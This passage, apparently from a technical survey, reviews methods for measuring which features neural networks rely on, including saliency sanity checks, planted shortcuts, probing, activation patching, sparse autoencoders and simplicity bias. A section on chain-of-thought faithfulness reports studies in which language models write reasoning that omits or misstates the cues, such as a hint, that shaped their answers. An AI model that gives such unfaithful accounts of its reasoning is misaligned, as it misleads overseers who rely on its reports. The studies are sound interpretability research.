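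Unusual inputs are sometimes useful, because a researcher who wants to predict the harm from a shortcut has to separate features that went together in training. The replacement values should produce combinations that occur in training if the claim is about normal use, and combinations expected later if it is about deployment. Sunshine at midnight suits neither kind of claim, but sunshine with the vents shut may well suit a claim about deployment.

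### Scores from networks with random weights

A saliency map shows the attribution score of each pixel in an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, working back from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

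Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which scores image regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately. The formula helps explain this because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between each pixel and its baseline, so a white digit on a black background shows up in the map whatever the network has learned.

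Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. If each picture contains only a digit, two very different networks may both respond to the digit's pixels, and similar maps would then be correct. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test rewards any map that changes, so pure noise scores very well. They add that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the patch does not affect the output before or after randomisation, and a faithful map should show this both times.

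Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring parts of an image and checking whether the highest-scoring regions affected the output most. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed both the gradient and integrated gradients on this test, so the sanity checks are a poor way to rank methods. But the objection about intact lower layers does not apply when every layer is random, and a map that stays the same even then cannot show what training added.

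### Networks with a planted shortcut

A stronger test uses networks already known to rely on a particular feature. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. Because the labels were random, only the alteration predicted them, so a network had to rely on it to reach high accuracy.

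They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on new images. For these networks, an ideal method would place nearly all its attribution inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but where the region covered 40% of the image, it placed an average of 69% there, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when its absence caused a negative prediction. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scored internal features instead of inputs, SHAP likewise did better when the researchers inserted something into a text than when they deleted something, where it was near chance.

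Zhou and colleagues also tested partial reliance by keeping the original label with probability *r*. A model can then reach an accuracy of at most *r* using only the bird and 1 using only the alteration, while guessing gives 0.5. With accuracy as the payoff, the Shapley value of the alteration is at least ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *r*)]. The Shapley values of the bird and the alteration sum to 0.5, so the alteration's share is at least 1.5 − *r*, or 70% when *r* is 0.8. As *r* rose, SHAP scores fell as predicted for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

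The result was even weaker for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached 97% accuracy, so it must have used these words. Many researchers treat the weights in a network's attention layer as a sign of which words matter, but the altered words received 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

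A useful method must also avoid flagging features that a network does not use. In experiments with tags, Adebayo and colleagues scored each saliency map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated gradients scored 0.79 for dog-breed classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.77 for those that did not, so someone looking at the maps for tagged images would have had almost no way to tell the two kinds of classifier apart. None of the methods reliably revealed a dependence on a blurred background.

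The ideal map is open to question because a network that follows the tag when the tag and the dog conflict may also be using the dog. Zhou and colleagues' random labels avoid this problem. But a flawed ideal map does not explain why scores were nearly as high for classifiers that did not use the tag as for those that did.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When participants did not know what shortcut to look for, none of the three kinds of explanation led them to reject the faulty classifiers conclusively. When they did know, only a method that tests for concepts named by the user brought the median rating down to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports, in response, that the explanations contain significant information about unknown shortcuts. Both findings can be true, since a statistical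 comparison may pick up differences that a person would miss.

Later evaluations have varied the kind of data and the strength of the shortcut. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting, which guarantees that the right answer is known but makes the tests unlike natural data. *GRAFT* (2026) plants features in the data for graph networks, which process items and the links between them. Its method, which builds on integrated gradients, ranked the planted feature in the top three in all 11 combinations of data set and network, and first in nine. This is a better detection record than the image methods had, but the researchers were testing their own method, and a ranking does not show how much the network uses the feature.

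*Hide and Seek* (2026) trains 11 image classifiers that rely on a coloured block to different degrees. The block appears in between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, rising by ten percentage points from one classifier to the next. As the block becomes more common, the classifiers depend more on it and less on the real content of the images, so a good attribution method should give the real content lower scores. The paper measures this with a correlation across the classifiers, which tests whether the scores move in the right direction. A method whose scores were always a tenth of the correct size would still get a perfect correlation, so this design can't validate a reliance ratio.

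Many applications have no known answer to compare with. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines language-model failures on four realistic benchmarks and finds that, on three of them, a heatmap over the input was usually enough to reveal a likely cause. In one case, a small model gave too little weight to the word "comma" in its instructions. These diagnoses suggest what to test next, but they depend on a person finding the heatmap convincing. Saliency maps for game-playing agents raise the same concern.

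### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some questions, failures like these have a more basic cause than a lack of refinement in the methods. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. In the paper's sense, a method is linear if it scores each feature separately whenever the network's output is a sum of functions of the individual features.

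With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Suppose the input *x* is 1 and the baseline *b* is 0. One function might rise from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stay flat. Another might fall from 0 to −1 over the same range, then climb steadily back to 0 as the input reaches 1. The first function is flat near *x* but gets a score of 1, while the second has a slope of 2 there and gets a score of 0.

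The general proof works in the same way. Fix how the network behaves close to the input, then bend the function somewhere between there and the baseline until the score takes any value desired. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or do nothing. In the worst case, any rule for deciding between two such possibilities satisfies

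$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

where these are the probabilities of answering correctly under each possibility. Tossing a coin already achieves 1. The theorem requires a model family that can represent the bent functions, which includes most neural networks, and a baseline that extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. It does not apply to linear models, for which the scores are correct.

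If a model has only one feature, the scores correctly give how much its output would change if that feature took its baseline value. Interactions between several features can make the scores wrong about this too. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₁/2, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 0.5, and it would drop to 0 if *x*₁ changed to 0. Yet the Shapley value and the integrated gradient of *x*₁ are both zero, because *x*₁ lowers the output by 0.5 when *x*₂ is absent and raises it by 0.5 when *x*₂ is present.

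The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores may be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets, as did two other methods that use only the area around the input. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method did much better than chance. A pixel is a much smaller unit than an object's colour or position, so the image results may not apply to larger features.

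One response is to give up one of the two properties, as *Prospector Heads* (2024) does with a method whose scores do not have to add up to the prediction. The theorem does not apply to this method, but its scores may still be inaccurate.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of defining the question exactly and then querying the network repeatedly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the question is whether a change of up to 0.05 in a feature can change the output by at least 0.01. Their formula for the chance of detecting such an effect with *n* random queries is 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ, or 92% with five queries. If ten features can change together, roughly 20,000 queries are needed for a chance above 90%. The method is therefore easy to use on one suspected feature but quickly becomes impractical for searching through combinations of features.

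### Measuring a reliance ratio

To measure reliance by changing an input, a researcher first has to specify the alternative input. Suppose a greenhouse has two outdoor thermometers that always agree, and the best forecast rises by 0.8 degrees for each degree the outdoor temperature rises. Lowering one reading by 4 degrees creates a disagreement that never occurred in training, while lowering both by the same amount on a winter night produces readings from an ordinary, slightly colder night.

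The choice also determines whether there is a correct response to compare with. As long as the thermometers agree, any two weights that add up to 0.8 give the best forecast, so neither thermometer has an optimal weight of its own and a separate reliance ratio for each would be meaningless. The joint ratio is well defined. It is the fall in the network's forecast when both readings drop by 4 degrees, divided by the 3.2 degrees by which the best forecast falls. If the researcher wants to know what happens when one thermometer fails, the benchmark has to come from a model that allows for failures, because allowing for them should change the best response to readings that disagree.

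Before using an attribution method to decide which of the real model's inputs to test, a researcher should check that the method works on networks whose reliance on a planted feature is known, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. At least one of these networks should depend on the feature and at least one should ignore it, because the scores in the dog-breed experiment were so close (0.79 and 0.77). The planted feature should also resemble the suspected one, since a method that detects a watermark may still miss a blur.

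## Measuring which features a network uses internally

Suppose the last hidden layer of the greenhouse network holds two numbers, the indoor temperature and the strength of the sunlight, and the forecast is a copy of the temperature. The layer then contains the sunlight reading, but the forecast doesn't depend on it, so researchers have to distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses.

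### Probes and erasure

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, records one layer's activations, and trains a small model, usually a linear one, to predict the labels from those activations. In the greenhouse example, the probe would predict the sunlight without error.

A probe's accuracy means little on its own, because always guessing the most common label can score well and a probe can learn patterns unrelated to how the network works. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Hewitt and Liang (2019) that a probe can sometimes beat chance even when the labels are noise.

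To test whether a network uses a feature that a probe can detect, Elazar and colleagues erased the feature and checked whether the network's output changed. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from every activation, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the newest probe scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the network on the stripped activations.

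Erasure can remove more than the intended feature. A greenhouse is usually warmer on sunny days, so after the procedure removes the sunlight number, the next probe can still predict sunlight from the indoor temperature. The procedure then removes the temperature too, and the forecast becomes much less accurate even though it never depended on sunlight.

Elazar and colleagues use two controls when they erase a feature from a network. They remove the same number of random directions to see how much damage any such removal would do. They also give the feature's correct labels back to the network and retrain its final part. If accuracy does not recover, the erasure removed more than the feature.

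The model tested was BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Its accuracy before any removal was 94%. All figures in the table are percentages, except the number of directions.

| Property of the word | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
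| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property harmed prediction.

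The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weaker than the drop in accuracy suggests. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 dimensions at random damaged its predictions almost as badly. Restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 74%, so the erasure had also destroyed other information. The evidence is much better for broad parts of speech, where erasure lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by 4.5.

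BERT may also use phrase boundaries in ways that this test missed. The input in these tests included the word that BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions reduced it to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. Erasing a feature at one layer tests only whether later layers need it.

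### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another. For example, two greenhouse inputs might differ only in whether the vents are open, with the network forecasting 30 degrees when they are shut and 26 when they are open.

The researcher runs the network with the vents open and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it with the vents shut, but overwrites the activation of one component with the saved value and lets the later layers compute as usual. The component might be a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which moves information between words in a transformer. If the forecast is now 27, the component's share of the effect is

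$$\frac{f(\text{shut, patched})-f(\text{shut})}{f(\text{open})-f(\text{shut})}=\frac{27-30}{26-30}=0.75$$

This supports the causal claim that, for these two inputs, the component can pass on three quarters of the effect of opening the vents. The effect may take a different route on a cold night, and the shares of several components do not have to add up to 1.

Activations can be copied in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between denoising, which copies activations from a normal run into a corrupted one to see what restores the behaviour, and noising, which copies corrupted activations into a normal run to see what breaks it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, describes denoising as a test of which components are sufficient and noising as a test of which are necessary.

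The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a network copies a feature into two components, and the feature is 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one. The table shows what happens to the output when a researcher patches one copy.

| The output is 1 if | Noising one copy | Denoising one copy |
|---|---|---|
| either copy is 1 | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| both copies are 1 | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |

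In the first network, noising each copy separately would make both seem unimportant, but changing the input feature changes both copies and the output. This kind of redundancy can hide a component's importance without hiding the network's reliance on the input.

Patching can also suggest that a network relies on a feature when it does not. If the vents raise the forecast by 2 degrees along one path and lower it by 2 along another, patching either path changes the forecast by 2, even though the effects cancel and the forecast does not rely on the vents. A researcher should therefore compare the two original outputs before looking for the path that carries the feature's effect.

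Real language models have redundant components. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its 144 attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the name, and eight others are known backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. A backup head outranked an ordinary one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the three main heads were removed first, this rose to 94%.

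*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation when a language model recalls facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across model sizes and families, though the repair was incomplete. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already active in the intact network. For example, one component might add 3 to the score of the right word, and a later one might subtract 40% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component then lowers the score by 1.8 rather than 3, even though no backup has switched on. Under either explanation, the effect of removing a component understates what it contributes.

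Results also depend on what replaces the original activation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing how the input is corrupted, or how the output is measured, could change the conclusions. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states it would not normally enter. Testing a greenhouse network on sunshine at midnight has the same problem.

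### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition

Patching works only if the researcher can pick out sensible components. Single neurons are often a poor choice, because a feature can be spread over many neurons and one neuron can respond to several features. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better units by rewriting a layer's activations *h* as a sum of learned directions *d*, each of length 1 and each with a strength *z*. Training minimises

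$$\Big\|h-\sum_j z_j d_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the absolute-value penalty also used in soft thresholding and the lasso, and it makes most of the strengths zero for any one input. Researchers call the strengths latents, and there are usually many more of them than neurons in the layer.

The sparsity penalty λ is a setting of the tool, so raising it generally produces fewer active latents from the same network. A sparse description is therefore not evidence that the network uses few features.

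The latents can also reflect the data more than the network's own variables. Suppose one neuron is 1 when the sun is bright, another is 1 when the vents are shut, and the forecast adds one degree for each. An autoencoder with a latent for each neuron represents a bright afternoon with shut vents by setting both latents to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A third latent, pointing diagonally between the two, could represent the same afternoon without the other latents, at a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. If such afternoons are common, training favours the third latent. The autoencoder then has one active feature, "sunny with the vents shut", although the network uses two separate inputs.

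A useful check is to fit the same autoencoder to a network with random weights, a comparison Adebayo and colleagues used to test saliency maps. A latent that also appears in the random network cannot be evidence of something the trained network learned.

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. This makes it a sparse substitute for the layer's computation, and researchers can trace how latents affect one another. A cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of later layers.

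Even when few latents are active, each one can depend on many inputs. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* notes that after standard training, each latent is usually slightly sensitive to many earlier latents, whose combined effect can be large. The paper adds a penalty on connections and tests the method on a small six-layer language model. One latent that responded to capitalised words after "of" still had 169 connections, mostly to latents that seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. Counting connections would therefore have counted one word as more than a hundred separate inputs.

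The author describes these results as preliminary. Many latents and connections made sense, but a large share of the latents never activated and the reconstruction error was high.

Transcoders have also produced findings that would be hard to get from outputs alone. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but internal tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A counterfactual test could have shown that the hint mattered, but not that it determined a particular step.

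Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. In Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey describes a method that treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. The components should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed for each input. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps only the top few, and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.

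Sparsity is part of the objective here too. Sharkey was undecided about whether a trained network has a true decomposition or only a shortest description. He measures simplicity by the rank of the weight matrices, but even a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, can use input from every sensor in the greenhouse, as a single hidden neuron can.

### Checking a language model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can treat this text as another measurement of what the model relies on and check it against the model's behaviour.

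In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether models acknowledge cues that influence their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and kept the cases where the model switched to the cued answer. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence rather than merely repeating the cue.

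DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base without that training, did so 7% of the time. Models mentioned the influence of less obvious cues less often. When the cue was a black square beside one option, R1 mentioned its influence 25% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, the rate was near zero for every model. The models trained to reason also did better on a measure Chua and Evans used that penalises false claims of influence.

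Later results vary widely with the model, the cue and the judge. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a cue changed the answer. The models acknowledged the cue in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases. They acknowledged claims about their own previous answers least often (35.5%) and answers supposedly obtained through unauthorised access most often (79.4%).

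Young's overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and 82.6% with a second method that began by accepting any text that matched certain phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed. For the professor cue, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Young also found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in an earlier test by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit cues, changes to the model and looser judging criteria may explain the difference. A single acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret as a property of a model.

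Researchers also disagree about what it means when an explanation omits a cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the explanation may be incomplete without being false, since a short text cannot list every influence. They sampled many explanations for each question and measured the chance that at least one would mention the cue. For one small model and the professor cue, this chance was close to 90% with 16 samples.

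That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because 16 explanations would include at least one mention of the cue 89% of the time even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning it. Someone checking a model's reasoning normally reads one explanation. For cues hidden in metadata or shown by black squares, sampling more explanations made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence from tests that change the reasoning. When they substituted three dots for explanations that didn't mention the cue, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so those explanations had influenced the answer. They also found that an unmentioned cue can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also distinguishes influence that passes through the written reasoning from influence that goes straight from the prompt to the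 answer. An explanation may therefore help produce the answer without mentioning the input that influenced it.

The newest tests put cues where an AI assistant might encounter them in practice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and checked whether the answers followed those preferences. The evidence was either a summary or raw material such as emails, and the models received it either in the user's message or through a software tool. The study counted an explanation as open about the influence of these cues only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer.

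All 15 models disclosed cues less often when the cues came through a tool than when they came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also disclosed cues less often when they had to infer them from raw material. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

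These figures may include some answers the cue did not affect. Each question had two sides, so a model that picked a side regardless of the cue would match it about half the time, and the match rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by counting only cases in which the same model did not commit to a side without the cue. But when a match is accidental, the model has no influence from the cue to acknowledge, so if accidental matches were more common with tools, they could explain part of the gap.

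Some omissions in a model's explanation of its reasoning can be detected only with internal evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a model that added 36 and 59 using features resembling a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual method of adding digits and carrying the one. That explanation is coherent and gives the right answer, so reading it more carefully would not have exposed the omission.

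### What each method can establish

| Method | What a positive result supports | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information about the feature is present in a layer | The output may not depend on it |
| Erasure | Later layers use something in the erased directions | Erasure also removes correlated information |
| Activation patching | A component can pass on part of the feature's effect | Backups and opposing paths |
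| Sparse autoencoder, transcoder or parameter decomposition | Certain units are worth testing | The penalty and the data shape the units |
| Inserted cue | The answer relies on the cue | Chance switches; an explanation may omit the cue |

A researcher who only wants to know whether the greenhouse forecast relies on sunlight can change the sunlight reading without examining the network's internals. Internal methods are more useful for finding out why a network doesn't use an input. Suppose changing the sunlight reading has no effect on the forecast, but a probe can still recover the reading from the last hidden layer. The reading must have passed through the earlier layers, so they were not too narrow to carry it. The probe result doesn't show that the network learned to represent sunlight, because a network with random weights may also carry the reading forward.

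Probing the same network before training would help. If a probe could recover the sunlight then but not afterwards, training removed the information. The cause could be a penalty on large weights or training data in which the sunlight made no difference. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher would have to train new networks, changing the penalty in some and the data in others.

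## Experiments with planted features

Researchers can investigate why a network neglects a feature by training new networks on data they have made themselves. They then know how much a good classifier would use each feature. They can also check whether the network can represent the correct rule, which lets them distinguish a wrong model family from the other explanations.

### Ignoring features that predict perfectly

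In one of the first of these experiments, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of shapes with various colours and textures. They trained two standard image networks on labels that two of these features predicted equally well, then used probes to test how easily each feature could be recovered from the upper layers. Colour was much easier to recover than shape when those two features predicted the label, and shape was easier to recover than texture when those two did. In some layers, training made the less favoured feature harder to recover than it had been before.

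The same order (colour, shape, texture) held in networks with random weights. A researcher can therefore predict which feature the trained network will favour by measuring each feature's availability before training. However, these probes did not test whether the network's output depended on the favoured feature.

Hermann and Lampinen also used strings of 32 bits. Half the bits contained a feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a harder feature that requires comparing bits (an "exclusive or") and matched the label 90% of the time. In some cases, the easier feature suppressed the harder one even though the easier one predicted the label less well. These networks trained on only 256 examples, so scarce data may have contributed to this result.

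Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. In one data set, the simplest of 50 features needed one piece, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. Each of the other 49 arranged the examples in five bands of alternating class, which take four pieces to separate. Any one of the 50 features was enough to classify every example correctly.

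Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with 50 features and found that the networks used only the simplest one. Randomising that feature reduced the networks' ability to rank positive examples above negative ones to chance, while randomising the other 49 left it perfect. The researchers had rotated the data, so even a network that relied on one feature had to use all 50 input numbers.

Networks preferred the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less accurately than the rest. Shah and colleagues moved 10% of the examples into a narrow band where this feature gives no information about the label, so a classifier that uses it alone can be at most 95% accurate. The networks still relied on it exclusively. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

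The networks could learn the banded features. Shah and colleagues chose five and seven bands because ordinary training learns these patterns quickly when it has no simpler option. Researchers had no general definition of a "feature" and had mostly relied on artificial data where the features were obvious, so *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

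### Gradient starvation

This neglect may occur because the first feature a network learns removes most of the error that would have driven it to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its example, every input in a class contains one feature and only some contain a second, so the network learns the second more slowly.

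Starvation can occur even in logistic regression with two features. Suppose the label *y* is 1 or −1, the first feature equals 3*y*, and the second equals *y*. Both predict the label perfectly, but the first has larger values. The model multiplies the features by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the total. With the usual logistic loss, training in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

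$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=\frac{3}{1+e^{m}},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},\qquad m=3w_1+w_2.$$

Here *m* is the margin, which measures how confidently the model gives the right answer. As *m* grows, both rates shrink towards zero, whichever feature caused the growth. The table compares the second feature's weight when the model trains with both features and when it trains with only the second. All weights start at zero.

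| Training time | *w*₂, second feature alone | Rate of change | *w*₂, both features | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

At time 10, the second feature's weight is about a fifth of what it would have been alone, and it is growing a tenth as fast. The first feature's weight is always three times the second's, so the first feature contributes nine times as much to the total. If the two features later conflict, the model always follows the first.

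A few conflicting examples in training would change this. If the first feature is wrong in 5% of the training examples, those examples keep producing large errors, which increase the weight on the second feature. The model eventually classifies them correctly, but only after a little more than 20 units of training time. Without the first feature, it would have done so from the first update. So starvation can last indefinitely unless the training data contain conflicts, which can limit it to a delay in learning.

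In networks, a very small change in the data can determine whether starvation occurs. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could separate them, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, penalties on large weights, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to make it use both.

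The same network could represent a curved boundary for both data sets, and it learned one when a straight boundary left errors.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In Shah and colleagues' main data set, the features were equally predictive but differed in complexity. Hermann and colleagues built a data set in which they could set predictivity and availability independently. Each example has a core feature and a shortcut feature, and the two labels shift both features in opposite directions. If the label is *y*, the features are

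$$z_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise},\qquad z_c = y\mu_c + \text{noise},$$

where *s* stands for shortcut, *c* for core, and each noise term has variance 1. A larger μ makes a feature more predictive. For example, μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. The noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments.

To control availability, Hermann and colleagues multiplied each feature by a scale factor α and then spread it over 100 input numbers along a random direction:

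$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c.$$

Here *w* is each feature's direction. Raising α makes a feature stand out more in the input without changing what it reveals about the label. A larger α can represent a feature with a larger range of values or one that appears in many places, such as a background that fills most of a picture. The experiments also varied availability by passing a feature through layers of a random network, which a classifier would have to undo to recover the feature.

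They compared each trained network with the best possible classifier, which they found by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for this kind of data. Its weights are in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{shortcut weight}}{\text{core weight}}=\frac{\mu_s-0.6\mu_c}{\mu_c-0.6\mu_s}.$$

When the core feature and the shortcut both have a predictivity of 0.9, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's weight in the best classifier is 1. If the shortcut's predictivity falls to 0.85, the ratio drops to 0.4. At about 0.78, the ratio is zero, so the best classifier ignores the shortcut even though it would be right 78% of the time on its own. Below that, the shortcut's best weight is negative, because the shortcut is more useful for cancelling the noise it shares with the core feature than for predicting the label.

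Hermann and colleagues scored each classifier by testing it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They measured how closely its decisions followed the sign of the shortcut, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match, and subtracted the same measure for the core feature. This score runs from −1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature to 1 for one that uses only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal score is about −0.67, so a network that followed both features equally would score 0 and have a bias of about 0.67.

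The networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. This bias increased with network depth when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and a scale factor 64 times that of the core feature.

The results for different types of unit are more relevant to misspecification. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, was enough to produce a clear bias. A layer of another common nonlinear unit had the same effect. The best classifier for these data is linear, and a ReLU network can represent any linear rule, since *x* = max(*x*, 0) − max(−*x*, 0). The ReLU networks could therefore represent the best classifier, but they performed worse than the linear networks.

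The logistic model in the previous example was also linear, yet it strongly favoured the feature with larger values. The two results are compatible because many boundaries classify that example perfectly, and training produces only one of them. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap and the networks minimise squared error, which has a single best linear solution, so multiplying a feature by 64 divides its best weight by 64.

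Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a standard image network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's. They saw similar effects in photographs.

### What the network learns fastest

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks with the neural tangent kernel. This is a function of two inputs:

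$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

where *f* is the network's output and ∇ gives the effect on it of a small change in each weight θ. The kernel measures how much a training step on *x*′ also changes the output for *x*. In a linear model the gradient is the input itself, so the kernel is the product *x* · *x*′. In very wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant throughout training, which makes training much easier to analyse.

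The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across all the inputs, each with an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it. With squared error, the remaining error in a pattern after time *t* is

$$\text{initial error}\times e^{-\eta\lambda t},$$

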